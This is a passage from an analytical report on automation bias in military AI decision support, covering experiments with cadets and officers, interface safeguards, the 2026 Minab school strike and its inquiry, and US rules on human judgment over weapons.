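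Kahn and colleagues conclude that algorithm aversion was far more common than automation bias in both groups. The published counts do not establish this, because cadets may have agreed with the AI in most of the cases counted as rejections. The researchers acknowledge that their measure cannot separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's own answer. They recorded every first answer, so they could settle the question by counting only rounds where the participant and the AI disagreed.

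### Training, skill or something else

Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and exposure to AI made the cadets more careful, but say they cannot prove it. The cadets did know more about AI. Fourteen per cent answered both of the survey's knowledge questions correctly, compared with 0.3 per cent of the full public sample. They were also more sceptical, as more of them disagreed than agreed that AI is on balance more accurate than humans, while the young public clearly tended to agree.

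But in the adjusted analysis, a participant's background in AI did not significantly predict whether they followed wrong advice, whereas attending West Point did. The survey's measures of knowledge, familiarity and experience missed something about the cadets that affected how they responded to wrong advice.

Skill at the task is one possible explanation for the difference between the cadets and the public. The public scored 52 per cent in practice, barely better than the 50 per cent expected from guessing between two answers. People who are guessing have good reason to take advice from an extensively tested adviser. The cadets' advantage remained in the adjusted analysis, which took practice scores into account, but five practice rounds are a crude measure of ability. The groups also differed in nationality and survey year, and the cadets had been through competitive selection. The public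 answered in 2022, when few people had used a chatbot based on a large language model.

Defense One's *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* (2026) claims more than the experiment supports. The researchers compared two existing groups and trained neither. A much better test of training would randomly assign some cadets to a course on AI errors and then test all the cadets.

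The cadets did pay attention to what the experiment told them about an adviser's testing. They changed 8.5 per cent of their answers when the adviser had been extensively tested and 4.6 per cent when testing was still under way. Whether the adviser was human or an AI made almost no difference to them. The young public changed about 12 per cent of their answers in every condition. (Elsewhere in the paper, the overall rates of changing answers are about twice as high for both groups, so the differences between conditions are more reliable than the levels.)

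Kahn and colleagues take this as a sign of well-calibrated trust, since testing is a sensible reason to rely on a tool. In this experiment, however, the extensively tested adviser was wrong as often as the untested one. The cadets could not have known this, because they received no feedback after the practice rounds. Their response was reasonable, but it did not make their answers more accurate.

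An adviser that is right half the time on a two-way question is also no better than a coin toss, so a cadet who could identify most of the aircraft would have scored highest by ignoring it. Fielded software should be right much more often. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people make more automation bias errors with a consistently accurate system than with one whose accuracy varies. Users of a more accurate tool get bad advice less often but are more likely to follow it when they do.

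### Two earlier studies of trust

The public sample came from a larger project, reported in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023; published in a journal in 2024). Horowitz and Kahn gave the aircraft task to about 9,000 adults, roughly 1,000 in each of nine countries, including China, Russia and the United States. Participants changed 23 per cent of their answers after receiving advice. They changed answers more often when the aircraft was harder to identify, and less often if they had done well when practising.

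Horowitz and Kahn were mainly interested in how background knowledge affects reliance on AI. They combined respondents' knowledge, familiarity and experience into an index and estimated how often people at each level changed their answer on an AI's advice.

| Background in AI | Estimated share of answers changed |
|---|---|
| Lowest | 20% |
| Middling, at the peak | 25% |
| Highest | 16% |

They compare this curve to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people with a little knowledge of a subject overestimate how well they understand it. Complete beginners are wary of AI, people who know a little rely on it too much, and experts fall in between.

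The curve shows how often people changed their answers, not how often they were misled. Since the researchers randomised whether the advice was correct, some of the changes at the peak were improvements. The right-hand end of the curve is also based on relatively few people, because three-quarters of respondents scored below about 0.31 on an index that runs from 0 to 1. The finding is still a warning for armies that plan to give every officer a short introduction to AI, because it could move people from wariness to overconfidence.

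*AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) reports an October 2023 survey of attitudes among much more senior officers. They were at the US Army and Naval War Colleges, where many future American generals and admirals study. Each officer read nine invented scenarios about a large war in which the Army adopts a new AI-enabled technology. The scenarios randomly combined features such as the technology's precision, its degree of autonomy and the number of civilians killed. For each scenario, the officers rated their trust in the technology, and Lushenko converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1.

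Civilian deaths had the largest effect on trust, which was 0.31 lower in scenarios with the heaviest civilian losses than in those where at most two civilians died. Trust averaged 0.70 for the most precise systems and 0.59 for the least precise. It was 0.68 when humans and machines shared control and 0.59 when the system was fully autonomous. International regulation raised trust by about 0.09 compared with no regulation. Trust varied little with which other countries had adopted the technology.

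These results are evidence against the idea that officers trust any machine their superiors give them. But the officers stated their trust without time pressure and did not have to act on it. They also learned each system's precision and death toll from the scenario, which are the facts an officer in a real headquarters most needs and is least likely to have. Lushenko presents the study as evidence about strategic decisions, but the scenarios describe Army forces using the technology, which differs from advising a president on whether to go to war.

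### Soldiers who discounted the machine

*Black Box Warfare* (2026), by Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross, reports two other experiments, which gave military participants something closer to a targeting decision and used a replica of a real targeting system's interface. According to the abstract reprinted in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), the experiments involved 2,015 Israeli military personnel and produced strong evidence of algorithm aversion.

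Shereshevsky (2026) reports in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from software. The gap was especially clear when the strike would cause heavy collateral damage, and it disappeared when participants received more detailed information. Shereshevsky reports no evidence of automation bias and stresses that this is a single study with clear limitations.

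The comparison measures which source people prefer. Someone could approve fewer strikes recommended by software than by humans and still approve too many of both. Detecting automation bias in the sense used here would require knowing which recommendations were wrong and how often participants approved them.

The result is compatible with the accounts of officers in Gaza who approved Lavender's suggestions in about 20 seconds, though the two seem to conflict. Participants in the experiment were asked individually what they would approve, whereas the officers worked under an order that let them adopt the software's list. Kahn and colleagues make a similar distinction. If senior officers write standing procedures that tell staff to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, the fault is theirs, and testing individual operators for bias will not reveal it.

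*Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?* reports a test of 81 trainee officers that Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues ran in Australia in 2024. Each officer watched 12 clips of about 20 seconds through the sight of a simulated remote gun and decided whether to shoot a person approaching friendly troops. Their orders were to fire only after positively identifying hostile intent. Some clips had no labels, and others had right or wrong labels like those object-recognition software produces.

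The labels made no statistically significant difference, whether they were right or wrong. In one series of clips, participants were much less likely to decide correctly when the person held a camera than when the person held a rifle, which meant that many participants shot at someone who posed no threat. Correct labels did not measurably reduce this error, although there was plenty of room for improvement.

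Dobos and colleagues told participants beforehand that the labels could be wrong, and they think this warning may have led some to ignore the labels entirely. They also suggest that people prefer to rely on their own eyes rather than an unfamiliar tool. But with 81 participants, the experiment could have missed a moderate effect. In the clearer version of the camera-and-rifle clips, the best estimate was that correct labels had no effect, but the usual margin of error runs from about a third lower odds of a right decision to about 50% higher odds.

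### What short experiments leave out

In the West Point, Israeli and Australian experiments, military participants deferred to software less readily than much of the writing on automation bias would predict. In the aircraft and shooting tasks, participants could also see the evidence themselves. An officer reviewing a Lavender score or a Patriot classification has much less evidence to examine, and the software has often been right for months.

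The West Point survey took a median of 12 minutes, and the cadets were not tired or frightened. Cadets who used an AI adviser for a few rounds could not develop the habits of an operator who has seen one work correctly many times. They were also at the start of their careers, and Horowitz told Defense One that their training is "probably not representative of the average military right now". Kahn and colleagues would like to repeat the experiment with sergeants, officers from other services and people in mid-career.

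Each cadet also worked alone. In a command post, a report passes through several people, and each may assume that someone else has checked it. The captain of the Vincennes, for example, acted on false altitudes that a colleague called out. Teams can also catch errors that an individual would miss, so a team might do better or worse than a cadet working alone.

The experiment did not test errors of omission, a form of automation bias in which people fail to act because the machine raised no alert, as when a reviewer looks only at the objects that Maven has boxed. The cadets could not make this mistake, because an aircraft appeared in every round and they could change their answer only after receiving advice. When software searches video that nobody else will watch, errors of omission may be the more common kind of automation bias, and approval records will not reveal them.

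### Changing what the screen asks

Designers have tried several ways to make people think before they accept a machine's answer. Most experiments on these methods took place outside the military, on tasks such as medical decisions and data analysis.

The best-supported approach is to ask for the user's own judgment first. Researchers call this a cognitive forcing function, a step that interrupts automatic acceptance. *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on manipulation by chatbots, reviews the evidence and concludes that such steps reduce automation bias more reliably than explanations do in one-off decisions. Wilcox and Metcalf recommend the same approach to military planners.

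All participants in the West Point experiment committed to an answer before they saw any advice. This safeguard may partly explain the low rates of automation bias. On Maven's map, by contrast, the software's yellow box is already around an object when the analyst first looks. Kahn and colleagues did not include a condition in which the advice came first, so their results cannot show how much the order matters. If it matters a lot, cadets using an ordinary targeting screen would follow wrong advice more often than one time in 12.

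Forcing functions do not always work. *AI Watchdog* cites an experiment in which 373 participants predicted violence by psychiatric patients. Three forcing functions failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations, and they did particularly badly with people who do not enjoy effortful thinking. This is discouraging for targeting, which also involves judging how dangerous a person is from indirect evidence.

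A related method is to ask users why the machine might be wrong. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) describes earlier work in which this question reduced overreliance significantly more than standard explanations did. Doctors and pilots use similar methods, such as checklists or a rule that nobody may accept a diagnosis before naming an alternative. But users often found the most effective measures frustrating or cumbersome. Too much interruption can also make people perform worse. In a busy headquarters, staff might learn to type the same reason every time.

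Explanations have the most mixed record. They reduced algorithm aversion among the Israeli personnel and encouraged more thoughtful evaluation, but in other studies they made people more likely to accept wrong recommendations. Kahn and colleagues warn that simplistic or mentally demanding explanations can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI.

Five studies with 731 participants, which *AI Watchdog* also cites, help account for the difference. Explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than solving the problem unaided. If software marks the launch rail on a truck, a reviewer can check the mark in seconds by looking at the image. If its explanation is that a man's phone use resembles that of known militants, the reviewer would have to go through his records to check it. That explanation may make the score more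 convincing without making it easier to check.

Displaying a system's confidence is quick, and the cadets' results suggest that trained people notice it. The display helps only if the stated confidence matches how well the software performs under current conditions. The Air Force's overconfident experimental model would have most misled the cadets who paid the closest attention to its stated confidence. Most of the work comes earlier, because somebody has to test the software repeatedly and update the figures when the weather or terrain changes.

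These studies recorded accuracy, reliance and frustration, but none timed the remedies in a military headquarters. For scale, the reviewers in the river example have a combined 40 hours for 1,500 recommendations, or 96 seconds each. The times per item below are invented.

| Step added to each recommendation | Time per item | Total | Share of the 40 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read a confidence figure | 2 seconds | 50 minutes | 2% |
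| Read a short explanation | 15 seconds | 6 hours 15 minutes | 16% |
| Open the original image and check its date | 30 seconds | 12 hours 30 minutes | 31% |
| Identify the object before seeing the software's label | 60 seconds | 25 hours | 63% |

The first two steps fit easily into the shift, but they depend most on the software describing itself accurately. Requiring an independent judgment every time would leave 36 seconds per item for everything else, including the surroundings and the risk to civilians. A commander who wants both independent judgments and more time for the rest has to add reviewers or accept fewer recommendations.

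A less time-consuming version would hide the software's label in a random one in ten cases, which would take two and a half hours of the reviewers' time. The headquarters would also get a running record of how often its reviewers disagree with the software before seeing its answer. If they disagree in 15 per cent of the hidden cases but overrule the software in only 2 per cent of the others, the label is probably influencing them. Someone would still have to check whether the reviewers or the software were right.

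## The Iran campaign of 2026 and the Minab school strike

When the United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026, American staff faced roughly a thousand targets. Spending 30 seconds checking each of a thousand targets adds more than eight hours of work. That morning, missiles hit an elementary school in the southern town of Minab and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. A preliminary American inquiry found that the United States had struck the school by mistake.

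The school was on a target list because military records still described the building as part of the naval base next to it. The records were accurate when people wrote them years earlier. By 2026, Maven could quickly show commanders large numbers of such records. Accounts of the strike disagree about how far that speed, or trust in the software, explains why nobody caught the mistake in time.

### A thousand targets in 24 hours

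American forces are usually reported to have struck more than 1,000 targets on the first day. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* gives a similar number for targets suggested rather than struck, reporting that Claude, running inside Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 that day. Later totals make the number struck plausible. A Washington Post article in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) puts the American total at 5,500 targets by 11 March, or about 460 a day over 12 days.

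A thousand targets in a day can look frantic or fairly relaxed, depending on the calculation:

one target after another: 24 hours / 1,000 ≈ 86 seconds

20 reviewers always on duty: 20 × 24 hours / 1,000 ≈ 29 minutes

The 86 seconds is the average gap between targets, and would be the review time only if one person checked them all. The 29 minutes comes from the review-time formula and assumes 20 reviewers on duty at all hours, which would take at least 40 people on 12-hour shifts. At the average rate for the first 12 days, 20 reviewers on duty would each have had just over an hour per target.

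Much of the checking happened long before the day itself, though both figures are calculated as if it all happened that day. Specialised analysts designate a building as a possible target years in advance, under layers of oversight, according to a former senior defence official cited in Reader Supported News' *Trump Relied on Unverified Intelligence to Blame Iran for Deadly School Strike*. Planners later use Maven, sometimes with Claude's help, to draw up lists from that database, and can sort the targets by distance or probability of destruction. The United States and Israel also chose when the war began, so American staff could go through the opening targets before the 24 hours started.

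Other evidence points to less time. Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?* says that staff reportedly added hundreds of locations to lists of potential targets in the weeks before the attack. Palantir's Shyam Sankar claims that one person planned 2,000 targets in two weeks. Working 12 hours a day, that person would have had about five minutes per target, although others may have checked the results.

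A single target can also contain many buildings. If the average target had five, a reviewer with 29 minutes per target would have less than six minutes for each building. A reviewer could study the Minab base carefully, correctly conclude that it was military, and still miss the one building that was no longer part of it.

Even if reviewers are equally careful at any speed, a faster campaign makes its mistakes sooner. If 999 of every 1,000 target records are correct, forces striking 1,000 targets a day will hit about one wrong target every day. At 100 a day, they will hit about one every ten days, which gives them time to discover the first mistake and look for others like it.

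### A record that nobody corrected

The error survived at least five stages, and different people could have caught it at each one.

| Stage | Who could have stopped the strike | What they could see |
|---|---|---|
| The building is separated from the base, 2013–2016 | Analysts who kept the target record, and imagery analysts | Satellite pictures of a fence, new entrances and a sports field |
| An analyst notices the change, 2019 | The analyst's superiors, and the keepers of the main database | A note, but only in the tool that held it |
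| Staff prepare targets for the war | Senior commanders | Warnings that the intelligence was badly out of date |
| Final review, 24 to 48 hours before the strike | Reviewers and the officers who approved the target | The old record, and newer pictures if someone requested them |
| Launch, 28 February | The responsible commander, and in principle the crew | An approved target; for the crew, mainly coordinates |

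The New York Times (2026) used satellite images to date the fence between the building and the Revolutionary Guards' navy base. The images also show that the watchtowers near the building were removed, three public entrances were opened, a sports field was painted on the asphalt and the walls were coloured blue and pink. It is unclear exactly when the school opened.

The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which helps develop targets for the American military, still labelled the building a military target when it passed the data to Central Command. Officers are supposed to check older DIA data against imagery from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency. But the DIA had historically focused more on Iran's missiles, and on China and North Korea, than on Iran's navy, so a small naval site was unlikely to get frequent attention.

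The database was easy to neglect. According to The Decoder's summary of a Los Angeles Times investigation, it dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on people entering data by hand. Its automated replacement is years behind schedule, and in 2020 Congress's auditors criticised long-standing faults in the system. During the war in Syria in the mid-2010s, some target data were 10 or 20 years old. Even a record that was correct when entered can become false as a building changes, so the database will become less accurate unless somebody keeps checking it.

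In 2019 an American analyst noticed the changes at Minab and recorded them in a digital intelligence tool. The tool had no link to the official target database, and the information never reached commanders. Others reviewed the building several times without updating the record.

A letter of questions published by the Office of Senator Kaine (2026) describes the analyst's concerns as "ignored", which suggests that somebody read the note and dismissed it. The Los Angeles Times account suggests instead that the people who needed the note never saw it. Connecting the databases would deliver the note to them, but would not make a superior act on it. Senator Kaine asked what formal procedures analysts have for raising such concerns and what happens to a target afterwards.

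The age of the imagery may not fully explain the error. The Decoder, citing The New York Times, reports that the target imagery was seven years old, which would date it to about 2019. But commercial images from 2018 already showed the bright walls and a football pitch, according to 凤凰网's *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), a Chinese report on American media coverage. If both dates are right, a close look at even the old imagery might have raised doubts. Reviewers may have had a poorer image, or relied on the label and never looked closely at this building.

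### Warnings that commanders bypassed

In July 2026 CNN reported that senior commanders had received warnings about old intelligence and gone ahead anyway. Cohen writes in *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* that critical databases contained warnings that information on potential targets in Iran was severely out of date. Two of Cohen's sources said that commanders bypassed these warnings for "expediency", in a rush to provide targets at the start of the war, and that this contributed directly to the strike on the school. *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (The New Arab, 2026) reports that the warnings were part of the platform that staff use to develop targets.

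A commander could learn from these warnings that a record was old, but not that this particular building was now a school. The decision to proceed seems to have been general, in effect a rule that old records were good enough for the opening attacks. It sits well above the level of a single object on the ladder of abstraction, because it settled the Minab case without anyone having to consider that case individually.

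A commander might defend the decision by saying that the warnings covered too much of the list to be useful. The same alert on nearly every record does not help staff find the few dangerous errors. The number of targets with warnings would help to test this defence, but CNN's account, as Cohen and The New Arab relate it, does not include that number.

The time needed to check every target would also matter. If an analyst needed 15 minutes to compare the newest available image of a target with its record, checking a thousand targets would take 250 hours, or 12.5 hours for each of 20 analysts. The same team would need about a week of ten-hour days to check all 5,500 targets struck by 11 March. Collecting new images could take longer, but at Minab the existing ones were enough. Staff with less time could have started with the oldest records and the sites closest to civilian buildings.

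According to 凤凰网, American officials said that some Central Command personnel had expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent information in the basic intelligence on a target. This is harder to reconcile with CNN's account, because if warnings were already on the platform, it is odd that staff were waiting for the software to provide them. The warnings may have reached senior commanders but not the people working on individual targets. Or the software may have marked a record's age, while staff also expected it to detect that the contents no longer matched the site. Palantir says it is responsible neither for the underlying data nor for finding faults in the intelligence.

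A reviewer who takes the absence of an alert as proof that a record is sound makes an error of omission, but a commander who sees an alert and proceeds knowingly accepts a risk, as Israeli officers did when they adopted Lavender's list with a measured error rate. Both may have happened at Minab, at different levels of the same headquarters.

### The last review and the launch

*Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026), published by the news site Semafor, reconstructs how the US military usually vets a deliberate target such as the Minab base. Military lawyers examine the target list, which the United States has compiled over decades. In the 24 to 48 hours before a strike, people check again that each target is legitimate. If they notice something odd, they normally send it for further review by computer vision, which can find changes by comparing satellite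 pictures pixel by pixel.

Nobody has publicly established whether reviewers requested that comparison at Minab. People working from outdated information had little reason to request it. Because the software looks for changes only after a person becomes suspicious, this procedure gives little protection against a false record that looks normal. Running the comparison on every target would avoid this problem, but somebody would then have to examine the alerts.

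American doctrine also has a separate, optional step called target vetting, which checks the accuracy of the intelligence behind a target. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that it would be unthinkable for a commander to skip it on the first day of a new campaign. According to The Decoder, Central Command reviewed its targets before the war, but it is unclear whether that review included vetting.

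Officers at Central Command created the coordinates for the strike from the DIA's data. The weapon was a Tomahawk, a cruise missile that can fly to coordinates loaded before launch. The crew that fires one at a fixed building does not normally see the site, so it would be unlikely to notice a playground there. By that stage, only people who could re-examine the intelligence were likely to stop the attack.

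The timing of the strike added to the deaths. The school had announced that it was closing because of the war, but many parents told reporters they had half an hour or less between the first notice and the strike (Airwars, 2026). A teacher in the yard said the first missile hit at about 11:16 a.m. and the second less than a minute later. A Red Crescent doctor said staff moved a group of pupils to the prayer room after the first explosion, and that the second missile hit there. Planners who believed the building was naval had no reason to consider school hours, and the gap between the missiles was too short for anyone to assess the first and stop the second.

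### The number of dead

The best-supported toll is 156 or 157. In its 8 October update, Airwars, which compares official lists with independent reports, had identified at least 157 of the dead by name, including 123 children, all aged 13 or younger. In April, Minab's prosecutor lowered an earlier official figure of 168 to a final count of 156. That count comprised 120 pupils, 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver, a pharmacy technician and a six-month-old foetus. Of the 120 pupils, 73 were boys, although many reports call the school a girls' school.

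Higher figures still circulate. In March, OPB's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (2026) reported at least 165 civilian deaths. A July letter from senators, published by the Office of Senator Schiff (2026), cites reports of at least 175 dead, about 120 of them children. Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026) puts the total at about 180. Cohen says Iranian state media reported 182 deaths (168 children and 14 adults), though other outlets say the same media reported 168 deaths in total.

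Early counts were difficult because rescuers could not at first identify about 40 per cent of the bodies, according to an Iranian parliamentary spokesman quoted by Airwars. Forensic staff needed DNA tests to identify many victims. One boy is still missing, and searchers found only a sweater and a shoe.

A United Nations figure of at least 178 civilian deaths covers two attacks, which can make it hard to compare with these totals. The Korea Times' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* (2026) reports that the second attack hit a sports complex and residential area in the town of Lamerd on the same day. Subtracting 156 or 157 deaths for Minab leaves 22 or 21 for Lamerd, while subtracting 175 would leave only three.

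### Human error and reliance on software

The earliest accounts played down AI's role. In March, officials told The New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the mistake. Albergotti's sources blamed the people who collect intelligence and examine satellite photographs to build target lists.

In September Bloomberg reported on the Pentagon's unpublished inquiry. *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026) summarises the inquiry's findings as a chain of failures that included heavy reliance on AI-enabled systems. Pentagon officials have stressed that Maven does not independently select or remove targets and that human commanders decide on strikes, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), which also draws on Bloomberg.

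| Account | Explanation or finding | Role of AI |
|---|---|---|
| The New York Times, March | Outdated DIA data that nobody verified | Unlikely to be the cause |
| Albergotti, March | Analysts missed visible changes and public information | Might have prevented the error |
| Cohen, July | Commanders bypassed warnings about old intelligence | Not given as a cause |
| Bloomberg, September | Old intelligence, wrong classification and compressed timelines | Heavy reliance contributed |
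| Pentagon officials, September | Inquiry not released | Supports people, who make the decisions |
| UN mission, September | Reasonable grounds to believe the attacks were indiscriminate | Not part of the reported finding |

Most of these accounts are compatible. Albergotti explains how the error got into the target data, and Bloomberg's report helps explain why it stayed there. People created the false record and may also have trusted the software to expose it. A headline that blames humans and clears AI treats the two as alternatives, when both may have contributed.

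Albergotti also claims that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake. This is plausible, since software can compare far more images and documents than a person can, and Reuters found the school in Iranian business listings. But the argument applies to software that has access to such listings and is instructed to search them. Central Command added more open-source information and new consistency checks to its targeting process only after the strike, which suggests that it had not been using Maven this way.

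There is also good evidence that this kind of error can happen without AI. In 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three Chinese citizens, because the CIA had mistaken the building for the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency. According to the New York Times, the CIA had relied on outdated maps, and military planners assumed it had verified the site. Some staff appear to have made a similar assumption about Maven in 2026.

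Software may still have contributed by speeding up target preparation. The building would probably have been in the database without Maven, but a staff able to prepare only 100 targets might have left it until later or checked each target more thoroughly. They might also have struck it on the first day anyway, since President Trump had made Iran's navy a priority. Settling this would require the inquiry's record of when the target entered the plan and who reviewed it. More than 120 Democratic members of Congress wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth in March to ask how extensively AI was used in the Iran strikes, according to Albergotti.

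The reports on Claude are no more conclusive. The New York Times writes that Claude does not directly create targets but works with Maven to identify points of interest for intelligence officers. The Decoder reports that it suggested targets, which could mean either drawing them from an existing list or discovering new ones. If the software only moved the old record up a list, it would have repeated a human mistake and made that mistake more likely to lead to an early strike.

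The Pentagon's statement that humans decide is consistent with every account in the table, but it addresses only who approved the target. Particle News' *Pentagon Probes AI Role After U.S. Strike On Iranian School*, from a news aggregator, reports that Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, also insisted that people had approved the strike. Neither statement indicates whether the approving officer saw the date of the intelligence, a current picture or the warnings that CNN described. Those details determine whether the officer had a real chance to notice the school.

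On 17 September, the UN fact-finding mission on Iran reported "reasonable grounds" to believe that the United States had committed a war crime at Minab and Lamerd. The UN Human Rights Council created the mission in 2022, and the Bangladeshi jurist Sara Hossain chairs it. Naharnet's *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* (2026) quotes the crime as "launching indiscriminate attacks" that kill or injure civilians or damage civilian objects. The mission also accused the Iranian authorities of crimes against humanity towards Iranians. The finding against the United States is not a conviction, and a court would have to apply its own tests of fault to particular people. But it challenges the idea that an outdated database makes the strike merely an accident.

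### More AI checks after the strike

Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir have made dozens of changes to Maven since the strike, according to The Yeshiva World. The system can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies, and help analysts judge whether a building is in military or civilian use. Staff have more public information about civilian activity around potential targets. Central Command has also strengthened its procedures for refreshing planned targets before anyone authorises a strike.

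These measures fit the Minab case well. The entrances, the sports field and the business listing were all public, and software could check every target for such signs, even when no reviewer was suspicious. The changes also make Maven do some of what staff had apparently expected it to do before the war.

The improved checks will still miss errors and raise false alarms. Suppose that five of 1,000 targets are wrong, and that the software flags four of them along with one in ten of the correct targets. Reviewers then receive about 104 alerts, only four of which are real. Examining them at 30 minutes each takes 52 hours, a manageable load of less than three hours for each of 20 reviewers. The greater danger is that reviewers who have dismissed 25 false alerts for every real one will start dismissing them by habit, and will treat the fifth wrong target as correct because the software did not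 flag it.

Public information can also mislead. An enemy that knows about the checks could list a headquarters as a clinic, and a school might have no listing. When sources conflict, an analyst therefore has to investigate, and someone has to put the target on hold until the analyst has finished. If a commander can bypass the new alerts as easily as the old ones, better detection will achieve little. A stronger rule would block approval until a named officer had resolved the alert and recorded the reasons.

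Maven also cannot correct the military's authoritative databases by itself. This limit is useful because software that rewrote its own sources could spread an error widely. But if an analyst removes a school from one strike plan without correcting the original record, the building can reappear on the next list. Despite the changes, some defence officials and outside experts still worry that old or incorrect intelligence could cause more deadly mistakes.

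Retired Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, the first director of Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that there was no excuse for a command that failed to verify its intelligence. He described targeting as a "moribund" career field that had declined over two decades of counterterrorism, and said that as early as 2017 he could barely find people to fill targeting jobs. If he is right, Central Command may lack experienced analysts to investigate the alerts it has added.

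At a congressional hearing on 16 September, witnesses said that human approval might not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). The Minab strike supports this point, since people reviewed and approved the target without discovering that it was a school. It is weaker evidence that speed was the whole problem. The final review took place under pressure, but analysts had had about seven years to correct the record after one of them noticed the change.

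### Cuts to civilian-protection staff

The Pentagon had also cut the staff whose job is to prevent civilian deaths. Its Civilian Protection Center of Excellence went from 40 people in January 2025 to nine by the end of that year, according to a report obtained by The Intercept (2026). Two defence officials said staffing was still at that level in July 2026. The Pentagon also scrapped a database of civilian-harm records and began developing an AI assistant to speed up assessments. The Daily Beast, citing Politico, reports cuts of up to 90 per cent in Pentagon oversight offices.

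These cuts came before the war and could have affected both its planning and the later investigation. It is less certain that they contributed to the Minab strike. The published reconstructions place the error in intelligence agencies and Central Command, and do not show that anyone from the centre would have examined this building. But 40 specialists could have supported the planners of a large campaign much better than nine.

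The cuts also make it harder to learn from mistakes. Without records of past harm, the Pentagon has less evidence about which kinds of target record are wrong and how often. An AI assistant can summarise reports quickly, but it needs the records of past harm too, and nine people can check much less of its output than 40 could.

### An unpublished inquiry

The military knew early that the strike had gone wrong. An Associated Press report in The Philadelphia Inquirer quotes an official as saying that it had evidence almost immediately that the school site had been hit. The public explanations followed much more slowly:

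- 7 March: Trump said that Iran was responsible, without providing evidence. The next day the research group Bellingcat authenticated a video of a Tomahawk hitting a site beside the school, according to ProPublica.
- 11 March: News organisations reported that preliminary findings pointed to the United States and that the Pentagon had opened a formal investigation.
- April: The investigating officer, a general from outside Central Command, submitted a report to that command.
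- 19 May: Admiral Cooper said that the investigation was "coming to an end". He later testified that the incident "correlated" with an American attack.
- July: Senators demanded the complete, unredacted investigation. Trump told Fox News, "I don't think there can be a conclusive report".
- Late September: The inquiry was still unpublished, and the United States had not officially accepted responsibility.

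A second dispute concerns the three-stage damage assessment that normally follows a major strike. Within a week, analysts had completed the first two stages, which indicated that the United States was responsible. The third, which the DIA usually conducts, is a study of all the relevant imagery and intelligence. Cohen's sources said that nobody had ordered this stage by early July and called the omission unprecedented for such a notable strike.

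An official told Cohen that the formal investigation was meant to replace the DIA's review, because the inquiry needed to be independent of agencies involved in the strike. That concern is reasonable, since the DIA had supplied the faulty data. But one of Cohen's sources said that both reviews could have taken place at once, and that the DIA's work could have served as evidence without deciding who was at fault. Cohen's sources also linked the decision to an embarrassment in 2025, when a third-stage DIA assessment contradicted Trump's claim that American strikes had "obliterated" Iran's nuclear programme. The agency's director later lost his job.

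Central Command gave only a handful of officers access to the interviews from the investigation. The sources told Cohen that this kept useful lessons from commanders who were still launching strikes against Iran. The official said the delay after April was for further examination, because the failures went back years and involved several layers of possible mistakes.

That explanation fits the history of the Minab record, but it also shows that responsibility will be hard to assign. The analysts who left the record unchanged, the commanders who bypassed the warnings and the officers who approved the target each had a different opportunity to prevent the strike. None of the published accounts names anyone who has faced discipline or charges. The Pentagon released its investigation of the Vincennes shootdown, including the ship's data, within a year. Nothing comparable is public for Minab, so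 outsiders still cannot establish what the approving officers saw on screen.

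## Command responsibility and the rules on human judgment

Even if the Pentagon published everything the approving officers saw before the Minab strike, lawyers would still have to work out who had broken which rule. Directive 3000.09, the best-known American policy on human control over force, covers weapons rather than software like Maven. The law of war applies to every strike, whatever software the staff used, but its criminal rules mostly punish people who knew what they were doing. Several people's careless mistakes can therefore lead to a strike that kills civilians without anyone having committed a war crime.

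### What Directive 3000.09 covers

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) is the latest widely available version of a directive first issued in 2012. It requires designers to build autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Further rules depend on whether a person or the weapon selects the target.

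| Type of weapon | Who selects the target | Example | Special senior approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous | An operator | A missile that homes in on a tank the operator chose | No |
| Supervised, for defence against fast or massed attacks | The weapon, while an operator can stop it | Patriot in automatic mode against missiles | No |
| Most other autonomous weapons | The weapon | A drone that searches an area and attacks any tank it finds | Yes, before development and again before fielding |

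Three senior officials, including the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, must approve each time. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the approvals for urgent military need.

The directive does not require a human in the loop. Horowitz (2025) writes in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* that Pentagon officials, think tanks and world leaders often mistakenly cite such a requirement. Senior officials may approve a weapon that attacks without further human action, as long as people can exercise appropriate judgment in planning and using it.

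"Appropriate" has no agreed definition. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* reports that in 2016 American diplomats described the vagueness as deliberate, because the right level of judgment depends on the circumstances. An air-defence crew may have only 90 seconds to decide, while a planner may have weeks. But without a figure or a test, it is hard to show that a particular review fell short.

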